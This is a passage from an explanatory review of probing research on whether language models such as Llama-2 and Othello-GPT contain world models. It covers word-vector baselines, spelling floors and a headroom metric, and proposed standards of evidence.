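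where *K* is the yearly average of *g*(*u*)*g*(*u* + *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ). Suppose *g* is a cosine wave that makes each word 50% more common than average at its peak and 50% less common six months later. Two words that peak together then co-occur 12.5% more often than chance, two that peak three months apart co-occur exactly as often as chance, and two that peak six months apart co-occur 12.5% less often.

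Co-occurrence in this model depends only on the time between the words' peaks, so translation symmetry follows from the hidden variable and no longer has to be assumed. The circle is also hard to destroy in this model, because the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. In a large vocabulary, changing a few entries in the co-occurrence matrix barely affects them.

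*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) had given a similar explanation for analogies such as "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen". In that explanation, the hidden variables were discrete attributes rather than positions on a continuous scale. Karkada and colleagues showed that a model with both kinds of variable still produces the circle.

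Places may work in the same way. *World Properties without World Models* identifies words whose static vectors track longitude. The vectors for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred" are more similar to those for places further east, while the vectors for American university names such as "Purdue" are more similar to those for places further west. The strongest correlations between these similarities and a coordinate reach 0.45, though these are the most extreme of nearly 16,000 words. None of the words gives a coordinate, but together they could carry a lot of information about location.

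### A map of the world or of the text?

The theory makes probe results alone weaker evidence for world models. Counting nearby word pairs and finding the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix is enough to produce a timeline that a linear probe can read, without any reasoning about dates. Llama-2 may do much more than this, but a readable map is not evidence that it does. Matching shapes in a language model also don't show that it learned them from pair counts, since a model that worked out the calendar another way might also put the months on a circle.

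But the counts have this form because the text reflects the world. Winter affects what people write about, and therefore which words occur together. The embedding recovers the order of the months from these patterns even after the researchers remove the direct evidence for it. In the hidden-variable model, the circle represents the variable that helped generate the text. Calling the embedding "only statistics" correctly describes how it was computed but doesn't explain why the statistics contain a circle.

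The embedding still reflects the world as people write about it. The word vectors for years form a curve that is smooth except for kinks around the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars. The same kinks in a language model would suggest that its timeline depends on how much people write about each year as well as on the calendar.

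A map of the night sky is harder to explain by simple co-occurrence counts. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded such a map from most of the open models they tested, which had around 100 billion parameters. In all but one, the highest share of variance explained ranged from 65% to 85% across models, and the lowest median error from 12 to 21 degrees. Yet in the Wikipedia extract from which Storan and colleagues recovered their circle of months, how often stars and constellations appeared together was almost unrelated to their positions in the sky, with a correlation of 0.01.

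Storan and colleagues did find a relation in four of 24 astronomy books. Embeddings made from those four books placed 39 objects on a rough sphere, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to their true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. The similarity was 0.92 for 188 objects in Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would close the gap.

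The researchers chose the four books because their word counts tracked the sky, so the result shows only that some texts contain such a map. If the language models learned the map of the sky from pair statistics, they probably had to separate the statistics of stargazing guides from those of other texts that use the same names. A single table of counts for all text can't separate them, but a model that processes context might.

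The theory explains how the geometry could arise but doesn't cover how a model uses it. Karkada and colleagues cite other work in which language models use circular representations to add months or days. A circle learned from pair counts could be used for this as well as one learned any other way.

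## 2026: Static word vectors rerun on the same places and people

Word statistics can produce a map that a linear probe can recover, but the theory gives no estimate of how much of Llama-2's map they could explain. Elan Barenholtz, a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, measured this in *World Properties without World Models*. The first version, from March 2026, used 100 cities and 194 historical figures that Barenholtz selected. Probes on static word embeddings predicted the coordinates of about 20 held-out cities with an R² between 0.66 and 0.87, but these results can't be compared directly with Llama-2's because the test was so small and used different names. The revised version reran the probes on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and people.

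### The same probe on simpler vectors

Barenholtz kept the original names, training-test split and ridge regression probe, and changed only the probe's input, from Llama-2's activations to the average of the static vectors for the words in each name. For "Caspian Sea", the input is the average of the vectors for "caspian" and "sea". The vectors came from three standard collections, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, with 300 numbers per word. Averaging ignores word order, and the name gets no further processing, so any geographic information in the average comes from how people use the words in text.

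| Input to the probe | Coordinates, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The collections lack vectors for some names, so their scores cover 85% to 92% of the places and 97% or 98% of the people.

Averaged word vectors therefore explain at least about half of the variance in location, but the gap to Llama-2 is still large. The typical error in the predicted coordinates is about 64% of the standard deviation of the true values for fastText and 34% for Llama-2-7B.

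Barenholtz also extracted activations from Llama-2-7B and from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, to score every input on the same names. The new Llama-2 probes reached an R² of 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death, nearly identical to the published figures. On the names that GloVe covers, Llama-2's R² was 0.28 to 0.41 higher than GloVe's and Pythia's was 0.21 to 0.29 higher, differences too large to attribute to chance.

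The number of dimensions explains very little of this advantage. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, compared with 300 for the static vectors, but when Barenholtz reduced the activations to their top 300 principal components, R² fell by only 0.01 or 0.02.

Llama-2 starts with a static vector for each token. Averaging these over a name gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as the ready-made word vectors. At the best layer, the scores are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78. Most of the gain must therefore come from what the layers do with the name, rather than from averaging its token vectors.

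### Vectors for identified entities

Some of that processing may be working out which place or person a name refers to. For example, the places include "Iowa's Dallas County", and its averaged vector includes the vector for "dallas", which probably reflects the city in Texas more than anything in Iowa. A language model can use the rest of the name to correct for this.

To give static vectors the same benefit, Barenholtz used a tool that learns a separate vector for every Wikipedia article. Yamada, Asai and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia2Vec*, describe its training. The tool adjusts an article's vector so that it predicts the words around links to that article and the other articles that share a link with it. For an article *e*, the predicted probability of a word or article *c* is

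*P*(*c* | *e*) = exp(*V*ₑ · *U*_c) / Σₒ exp(*V*ₑ · *U*ₒ)

where *V* and *U* hold two learned vectors for each item, and the sum runs over all the items that *c* could have been. Training raises this probability for the words and articles that do occur with *e*. The vector for the county in Iowa then reflects text and links about that county and not about the city in Texas. The tool skips tables and infoboxes, the summary panels where Wikipedia often lists coordinates.

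The next table covers only the test names that have such an entity vector, 5,984 places and 4,707 people.

| Input to the probe | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error (km) | Year of death, R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
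| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For people, the entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2, with a 95% interval for the difference in R² of −0.04 to 0.05. For places, they match Pythia but fall 0.11 short of Llama-2.

The median errors show a difference in precision that R² partly hides. Suppose one probe misses every latitude by 10 degrees, while another misses nine out of ten by 1 degree and the tenth by 31.5 degrees. Both have an average squared error of about 100, and so about the same R², but their median errors are 10 degrees and 1 degree. The errors of the entity vectors and Pythia must differ in a similar way, because Pythia's median error is half as large at about the same R². Llama-2 is better on both measures, and half of its predictions are within 758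 kilometres of the true location.

The entity vectors also have an unfair advantage, because Barenholtz supplies the identity of each place or person, which Llama-2 has to infer from the name. The vectors are also trained on Wikipedia, the main source of the datasets, using its links as well as its words. An article about a town usually links to articles about its region and country, so its vector can encode the country almost directly. When Yamada and colleagues trained without the task of predicting linked articles, their score on a test of entity relatedness fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

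Barenholtz therefore treats the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations can reproduce most of the probe's performance once someone has supplied the right entity. It doesn't follow that Llama-2 reaches its scores in the same way.

The names in this comparison are also easier than the rest. Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places but only 63% of the people. Llama-2's R² for latitude is 0.89 on places with an entity vector and 0.70 on those without one.

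### The right country and the order within it

Gurnee and Tegmark had worried that a probe could look accurate by assigning coordinates to country labels. A small example with rounded latitudes shows how accurate such a probe would look.

| City | True latitude | Country average | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seville | 37 | 40 | 43 |
| Madrid | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bilbao | 43 | 40 | 37 |
| Helsinki | 60 | 63 | 66 |
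| Vaasa | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Kemi | 66 | 63 | 60 |

The average latitude is 51.5, and the squared deviations from it sum to 829.5. Predicting each country's average produces four errors of 3 degrees, so the squared errors sum to 36 and R² is 0.96. The last column swaps north and south within each country. Its squared errors sum to 144, which still gives an R² of 0.83.

A within-group correlation detects the reversal. It compares the true and predicted latitudes after subtracting each country's average from both. The correlation is 1 for a probe with the right order and spacing inside both countries and −1 for the reversed predictions. If a probe predicts only the country average, its predictions have no variation left to correlate.

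The results for the real places are much like the example. Barenholtz tested a predictor that is given each place's true country and returns the average coordinates of the training places there. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's scores. A predictor given the century of a person's death reached 1.00 after rounding. Llama-2's correlations within countries were only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and its correlation within centuries was only 0.12 for year of death. Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2 improves on word vectors mostly by sorting names into the right country or century.

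For the dates, this conclusion goes further than the correlations support. A century is a short stretch of a range of nearly 2,800 years, so a probe that reads a real but noisy timeline will also scramble the order within centuries. Let *w* be the share of the total variance that lies within groups, which is 0.004 for centuries, 0.04 for latitude within countries and 0.03 for longitude. If the size and direction of a probe's errors have nothing to do with the groups, its within-group correlation should be about

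*r* = √(*R*²*w* / (*R*²*w* + 1 − *R*²))

The table compares this expectation with the correlations that Barenholtz measured.

| Input | Latitude, expected | Latitude, measured | Longitude, expected | Longitude, measured | Year, expected | Year, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

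For years of death, the measured values are what a noisy timeline without century labels would produce, so they are not evidence that the models only sort people into centuries. For places, every measured value is well below the expected one. This suggests that the probes rely partly on country membership, most of all for GloVe.

Barenholtz also replaces each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for its true country, which raises R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The same caution applies, because averaging cancels random errors and so would also improve predictions from a noisy map.

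Word vectors could come to reflect countries because places in the same country share a language, a currency, institutions and neighbours, and texts about them share vocabulary. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that the Word2Vec vectors of two cities in the same country had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.24 for cities in different countries.

Most of the geographic signal in GloVe is spread over words other than country names. Barenholtz removed the 20 dimensions that best capture the vectors of 68 country names and retrained the probe. R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47, compared with a drop of 0.032 after removing dimensions based on random words of similar frequency.

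Newer language models are similarly uneven when naming a place from its coordinates. In *GPSBench* (2026), every model named the right city less than 25% of the time, but 80.4% of the wrong answers were in the right country. This benchmark tests the models' answers, and their activations may contain more geographic information.

### Removing the country from the activations

Llama-2's activations and the static word vectors might agree only because both reflect which country a place is in. Barenholtz first measured how much they have in common by fitting a linear map on the training names to predict the activations from the word vectors, then subtracting the predicted part. This removed at most a third of the variance in the activations but cut the R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the collection and the coordinate. Removing an equal amount of variance along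 random directions, or repeating the procedure with the word vectors assigned to the wrong names, made almost no difference to the R².

Most of what the probe reads from Llama-2 is thus linearly predictable from word vectors. Barenholtz next removed country and century information from the activations to test whether the overlap goes beyond it. The method was the same, except that the linear map started from country labels, which in effect subtracts the average for each country from the activations of its places. Barenholtz then trained a new probe to predict the coordinates from the remainder.

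R² fell to 0.01 or less for both coordinates and for year of death. Even a perfect map would show a similar drop, because when every country has the same average activations, a linear probe must predict the same average location for every country. It can then explain at most the 3% or 4% of the variance in location that lies within countries. For year of death, the limit is the 0.4% that lies within centuries.

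The correlation within countries is a better test. After the removal, Llama-2's rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude, and Pythia's rose to 0.47 and 0.49. The original probe's weights mainly separated countries, because nearly all the variance lies between them. Retraining lets the probe use differences within countries. Llama-2's activations therefore contain considerably more local detail than the first correlations suggested. For people, the correlation within centuries hardly changed, from 0.12 to 0.13.

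The local detail is not necessarily evidence of a map, because a probe with thousands of weights could learn that places in Scotland are in the north of their country and places in Sicily are in the south of theirs, without any general direction for north. Some of the place names include a state or province, which makes this easier.

Barenholtz then removed whatever else the word vectors could predict. Llama-2's correlations within countries fell to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 when random directions were removed. Within centuries, the correlation fell to 0.03. Word vectors thus account for some of the order within countries and nearly all of the weak order within centuries.

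Most of the order within countries remained after both removals, so Llama-2 represents some geography that a linear map from averaged word vectors cannot provide. Entity vectors might account for more of it, since they order places within countries better than GloVe's word averages do. For latitude, the correlation is 0.25 with entity vectors and 0.07 with GloVe's averages.

### Whole continents held out

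A random split tests a probe on new places from countries that also appear in its training data. Barenholtz also held out each of five continents in turn, trained the probe on the other four, and pooled the predictions for all five. The table gives the median errors in degrees of latitude and longitude.

| Held out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
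| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| Random places | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

Llama-2's pooled R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the held-out places were chosen at random. Always guessing the average location would have been more accurate. The static vectors also had negative scores, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors.

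Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had done clearly better than chance on held-out countries, with a proximity error of 0.170 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.5 for chance. Both results can be right, because the tests hold out areas of very different size and score the predictions differently.

When one country is held out, its neighbours are usually still in the training data, so a probe can place the country's towns near towns in those neighbours. Holding out a whole continent removes most of the neighbours too.

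A probe can also get a low proximity error without locating places precisely, because the measure only counts how many other predictions land closer to the true location. Suppose a probe put each town from a held-out country at a random spot among the other places on the right continent. About half of that continent's places would land closer to the town's true location. Each of the five continents contains between 7% and 31% of the places in Barenholtz's test, so the proximity error would be roughly 0.04 to 0.15. A probe can therefore reach an error of 0.170 by doing little more than finding the right part of the world.

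R² penalizes errors in position much more heavily. A probe that reproduced the shape of the Americas perfectly but put them in the wrong ocean could have a negative R². Gurnee and Tegmark saw a milder version of this error, in which the probe placed held-out countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance.

The continent test also requires extrapolation. Without the Americas, hardly any training places lie far to the west, so the training data barely determine which activations should correspond to 100° west. The wave patterns from word co-occurrence would cause the same failure.

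The country test is evidence that the probe doesn't merely add up separate country labels, though a probe that used regional features could also pass. The continent test shows that a linear probe can't learn latitude and longitude on four continents and apply them to the fifth. Llama-2 might still relate the continents to one another in a form these probes don't extract.

The difference between filling a gap and extending a range is clearer for dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of about equal size and held out one at a time. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814. For the three periods in between, it was 133, 108 and 97 years, close to the 101 years for a random split. This agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's results for held-out centuries.

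Some of the middle periods are more informative than others. The period from 1386 to 1599 is only 213 years long, so a constant guess anywhere inside it would have a median error of at most about 107 years, as good as Llama-2's 108. The period from 1600 to 1814 is a better test because most of the remaining people died before it, and guessing their average year of death would miss by well over 200 years. Llama-2's error there was 97 years and GloVe's was 183, so GloVe can also fill the gap, but much less precisely.

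### Evidence that static vectors cannot match

Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even for names outside the probe's training data, does not distinguish an internal model of the world from associations between words. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack such internal models. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about directions for pain and emotion in language models, where static vectors reproduce much but not all of the decoding evidence.

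The comparison covers only two of the six original datasets, and the largest model from which Barenholtz extracted activations was Llama-2-7B. Probes on a larger model might order places more accurately within countries or perform better when a continent is held out.

Averaging word vectors ignores word order and relations between words, so it may understate what text statistics can provide. A stronger text-only baseline could close more of the gap to Llama-2.

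Gurnee and Tegmark changed single neurons in Llama-2, and Heinzerling and Inui edited its activations. Neither experiment can be repeated on static vectors, because an averaged word vector has no later layers and makes no predictions. Probe scores from static vectors therefore can't explain the effects of those changes or count as evidence against them.

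## October 2026: Measuring both claims against what the input already gives away

Static word vectors provided one simpler baseline for Llama-2's map. In October 2026 Garg, an independent researcher, turned this kind of comparison into a general scale and applied it to both Othello-GPT's board and Llama-2's maps and timelines. The scale starts at the score that simple features of the input can reach without the network, and only accuracy above that score counts as evidence about what the network adds.

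### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Let *T* be the quantity a probe predicts, such as a latitude, and *I* the full input, such as the name of a place. The researcher chooses a restricted description *O* of the input, such as counts of the letter sequences in the name. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from *O* alone, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from *I*:

floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

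ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

Var(*T* | *O*) is the variance that remains in *T* among inputs with the same description, and E averages it over all descriptions. The headroom is the gap between floor and ceiling. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe scores 0 at the floor, 1 at the ceiling, and less than 0 below the floor. For targets with distinct classes, such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

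In Garg's test, the linear mine-versus-theirs probe on Othello-GPT gets 0.986 of the squares right. The floor is 0.81, and the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. The probe's share of the gap between them is therefore (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.93. Garg reports 0.92 because the unrounded floor is slightly higher.

The ceiling matters when the input becomes less informative. Garg showed this with small transformers that combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the network recovered about as much of the available information as before, even though the R² of a probe for the studies' total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to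 0.09, so the probe's share of the headroom between them went from 78% to 82%.

Garg could calculate both reference points exactly in that simulation. For published probes, Garg estimated the floor by training four predictors on *O*: a linear model, a small neural network and two ensembles of decision trees. Garg then chose the predictor that did best on a separate selection set and scored it once on the test data.

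For place names, this estimate differs from the floor in the formula. A full spelling usually identifies a place, so a person with an atlas could predict its latitude almost perfectly from the letters. The estimated floor is how well a predictor can do with only the letters and the probe's training labels. The headroom above it is what Llama-2 adds through knowledge from its training or through computation.

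### Othello without the flips

Garg built three floors for Othello, each including the features of the one before. The first uses only a square's position and the number of moves so far. The second adds the square's distance from the latest move, whether one of the last four moves was on it, and which player made that move. The third adds whether anyone has played on the square, which player did, and how long ago. The third floor therefore amounts to a board on which players place discs but never flip them, so the headroom above it comes from the flips.

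Garg ran the released network on 1,000 games of random legal moves and tested eight positions from each game. The table gives accuracies, followed by how much of the gap between the third floor and perfect accuracy each one covers.

| | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "empty" | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Floor 1: position and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor 2: adds recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
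| Floor 3: adds who placed each disc | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe, share of headroom | −30% | 92% |
| Nonlinear probe, share of headroom | 45% | 92% |

The first baseline's accuracy closely matches the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got in 2023 by guessing each square's most common state. The third baseline is correct on only about 64% of occupied squares, because later moves flip so many discs.

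With black and white labels, the linear probe does worse than a predictor that ignores every flip. Its accuracy of 74% is about what it would get by finding the occupied squares and guessing their colours. The linear probes of Li and colleagues reached 79.6% at the best layer in 2022. That higher accuracy could reflect some information about colour, but no more than a record of who placed each disc would supply.

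The two sets of labels have nearly the same floor, 0.80 and 0.81, so mine-versus-theirs labels are hardly easier to guess from the list of moves. Yet switching to them raises the linear probe's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.99. The improvement must come from the activations, from which a linear probe can read the results of the flips relative to the player to move. This supports the relative encoding better than the 2023 comparison with a random network did, because that baseline of about 35% was far too easy to beat.

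A probe can score below a baseline even when the activations contain information the baseline lacks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the word alone, even though the representation resolves the ambiguous cases.

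They solve this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then subtracting the first score from the second. When they applied this method to the language model ELMo, the second contextual layer's contribution to predicting parts of speech rose from 0.16 to 0.20 bits, close to the first layer's 0.22.

Garg ran the same test on Othello-GPT with linear probes, using the third floor's features as the baseline. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 with black and white labels and raised it by 0.18 with mine-versus-theirs labels. A linear probe for absolute colour therefore gains nothing from the activations once it has the record of who placed each disc.

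The nonlinear probe's 45% is probably too low. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, whereas Nanda and colleagues' linear probes needed around 100,000 training samples to converge. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe got 98.3% of squares right, or roughly 91% of the headroom above Garg's floor, though the test positions differ. This suggests that a nonlinear probe can recover most of the effect of the flips with enough training data. The linear mine-versus-theirs probe reached 92% with the small training set, as expected if its labels match the network's encoding and leave the probe less to learn.

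Garg also notes that a predictor with rules of thumb for flips would score higher than the third floor. Othello-GPT itself seems to compute the board with many such rules, and adding enough of them to the floor would remove most of the headroom without any change in the network. The 92% therefore shows that the activations reflect the flips, but not whether the network computes them with a compact algorithm or a bag of heuristics.

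### What the spelling of a name reveals

For places and dates, Garg's floor uses only spelling. Its features are counts of each sequence of two to four characters in a name. State names such as "Iowa" and endings such as "-shire" or "-grad" can narrow down the location. Garg used the same 186,669 names, headlines and titles as Gurnee and Tegmark, with the same split between training and test data, and compared the floors with their published R² scores.

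| Dataset | Spelling floor (95% interval) | Published R², 7B / 70B | Share of headroom, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.881 / 0.911 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.799 / 0.864 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | 0.219 / 0.359 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.785 / 0.835 | 46% / 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.788 / 0.885 | 75% / 86% |
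| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.564 / 0.746 | 21% / 54% |

The 7B model scores almost the same for historical figures (0.785) as for songs, films and books (0.788). But it captures only 46% of the headroom above what the input gives away for historical figures, compared with 75% for the works, because a name such as "Blanche of Castile" already suggests a period, while a work's title reveals little about its release date.

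Part of this difference may come from the data split, which keeps each creator's works together and so stops a predictor from dating a title by its creator's name. The floor for these works is also the least certain of the six, but the 7B model's share stays between 71% and 78% across the floor's interval.

Spelling alone explains 61% of the variance in the location of world places, or two thirds of the largest model's score. The models still explain 70% to 77% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained. Llama-2 therefore has much more information about where places are than a predictor can learn from their names, so clues such as "Iowa" can't explain most of the result.

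In New York, the 70B model's score lies inside the floor's interval and the 7B model's lies below it. Some of the names include a borough or a number. A predictor that learns which letters and numbers go with which parts of the city does about as well as the best probe, so these scores can't show that Llama-2 has a map of New York.

Gurnee and Tegmark had found that the largest model had its biggest relative advantage on this dataset, and they suggested that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that this advantage may instead come from larger models making better use of the clues in the names. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test with held-out boroughs had also given little sign of a map.

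The New York scores don't rule out a map either. Llama-2's activations could contain some real geography but have lost the spelling details that raise the baseline. Testing this would require giving a probe both the spelling and the activations, as in the conditional test on Othello-GPT.

### Spelling compared with word associations

Averaged word vectors give about the same baseline for world places as spelling does, with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 in *World Properties without World Models*, compared with 0.61 for spelling. Word associations account for much more of Llama-2's result only when each place or person has its own vector. The table applies Garg's formula to Barenholtz's scores for Llama-2-7B, with a ceiling of 1.

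| Baseline | Places, floor | Places, share of headroom | Year of death, floor | Year of death, share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.61 | 70% | 0.60 | 46% |
| fastText, word average | 0.59 | 71% | 0.57 | 50% |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 | about 50% | 0.80 | under 10% |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because the entity vectors come with each name already identified and cover only the easier names. The spelling floor might also be higher on those names.

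Barenholtz's subtraction experiment cut Llama-2-7B's R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, about the drop that the word vectors' own scores already imply. The subtraction leaves a remainder that is roughly uncorrelated with the word vectors. Adding GloVe vectors to the full activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the activations already contained nearly everything those vectors could contribute. The remainder's R² should therefore be about 0.88 minus the vectors' own R². The vectors score 0.47 to 0.59 on individual coordinates, which gives 0.29 to 0.41. The experiment mostly measures the same overlap in another way, so it adds little evidence that even averaged word vectors absorb far more than spelling.

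The spelling floor tests whether Llama-2 adds knowledge that a predictor can't get from the letters and the training labels. Llama-2 clearly does for the world map, but this doesn't answer Marcus's objection, because a model that has only learned that Dallas and Austin occur in the same texts also has knowledge that their spelling doesn't supply. Word vectors test whether Llama-2's knowledge goes beyond such associations. When each entity is matched with the right vector, Llama-2 keeps a clear advantage over the vectors on places but almost none on dates.

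Other baselines test other explanations for a probe's results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis with randomised networks or shuffled labels, to check whether random computation could have produced the same result. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how easily the probe itself can memorise arbitrary answers.

### Choosing the baseline in advance

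A probe can pass one of these tests and fail another. In 2022 the best linear probe on Othello-GPT beat a linear probe on a random network by about seven percentage points, but it did not beat Garg's no-flip floor. The result also depends on which of Garg's three floors is used. The linear probe for black and white discs recovers 33% of the headroom above the first floor and 24% above the second, but falls 30% below the third. A researcher who picked the floor after seeing these numbers could present the probe as a partial success or a complete failure.

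Garg therefore recommends that researchers state the target, the full input and the restricted description before looking at probe scores. Where no single description is clearly right, they should report several nested floors, as Garg does for Othello.

Two other papers from 2026 set similar conditions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier that sees only the text of the question. It reports the probe's lead over the stronger of these two baselines in percentage points. *Excess Separability* looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training by comparing two sets of test items. It requires a control with random labels and another that uses the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets.

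### How exact the percentages are

The shares for places and dates are approximate because Garg could not estimate their ceilings. Predicting a location from a name requires knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply, so Garg set the ceiling to 1. The true ceiling may be lower, since some names fit several places. If it were 0.95 for world places, the 7B model's share would rise from 70% to 80%. If a better predictor from spelling raised the floor to 0.70, the share would instead fall from 70% to 60%.

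The percentages also become unstable when there is little headroom. Garg examined published probes that infer a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from a conversation with a chatbot. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations was right 92% to 98% of the time. One education probe scored four percentage points below this floor, which gave it a share of −117%. Garg compares the raw scores in such cases.

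Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a test in which surface clues don't help. Garg gives the example of probes trained to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons between numbers, then tested on translations from Spanish. The wording-only classifier scored 0.49 on the translations, about the same as guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97.

Even a share close to 100% doesn't show that a network uses the information, because probes can still read the board in the last layers of Othello networks, where edits to it have no effect.

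## What should count as evidence of a world model

Researchers who agree on every measurement of Othello-GPT and Llama-2 can still disagree about whether either network has a world model, because they mean different things by the term. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition and offers a formal framework, one of several in recent years. Proposals made between 2023 and 2026 amount to roughly five standards. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and applies each to a network that has just read "The chest holds only a key. You take the key."

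| Standard | What it requires in the example |
|---|---|
| The state is decodable | A simple probe reads "empty" from the activations |
| It is decodable beyond a baseline | The probe beats a predictor that knows only which words occur in the text |
| The network uses it | Editing the activations to "full" makes the network predict words that fit a full chest |
| It is coherent and transfers | The network treats all stories that leave the chest empty alike, including unfamiliar kinds of story |
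| It supports flexible inference | The network can work out what the chest would hold if its lid had been stuck |

### Reading the state from the activations

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) say that a network has a world model in the weak sense if a probe can decode the state of the world from the network's activations. This is also the core of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2025 definition, in which a probe *g* recovers a simplified state φ(*w*). Researchers can test this without knowing how the rest of the network works. Both *g* and φ have to be simple. Otherwise, one could pick *g* at random, define φ(*w*) as whatever *g* outputs, and find a world model in every network.

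Even with simple functions, the standard may be too permissive, because almost everything correlates with something else. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a printed map of Toronto. It carries information about the city's streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. Nobody uses the map to find out about ink, so Yetman denies that it represents the ink.

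Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a similar objection. A classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's simulated weather even if the model has no variable for them. According to the objection, this would not show that the climate model understands jet streams, and finding the board state with a probe likewise does not show that Othello-GPT understands the board.

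Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. First, a linear probe can read the board state, so the information is easy to extract. Second, the probe's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and when they plotted them in two dimensions, the board's rows and columns appeared. Third, editing the network's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts. They concede that the second reply is preliminary, since some of the layout may come from the probing method and they did not test whether the network uses it.

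A climate model might pass all three tests, though. Jet streams are bands of fast wind, so they should be easy to read from the simulated wind speeds. The simulation's grid mirrors the layout of the atmosphere, and moving a jet stream would change the weather it predicts. The example is therefore a better objection to attributing understanding than to attributing a world model, because a climate model does model the atmosphere, even if it understands nothing.

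### Beating a baseline

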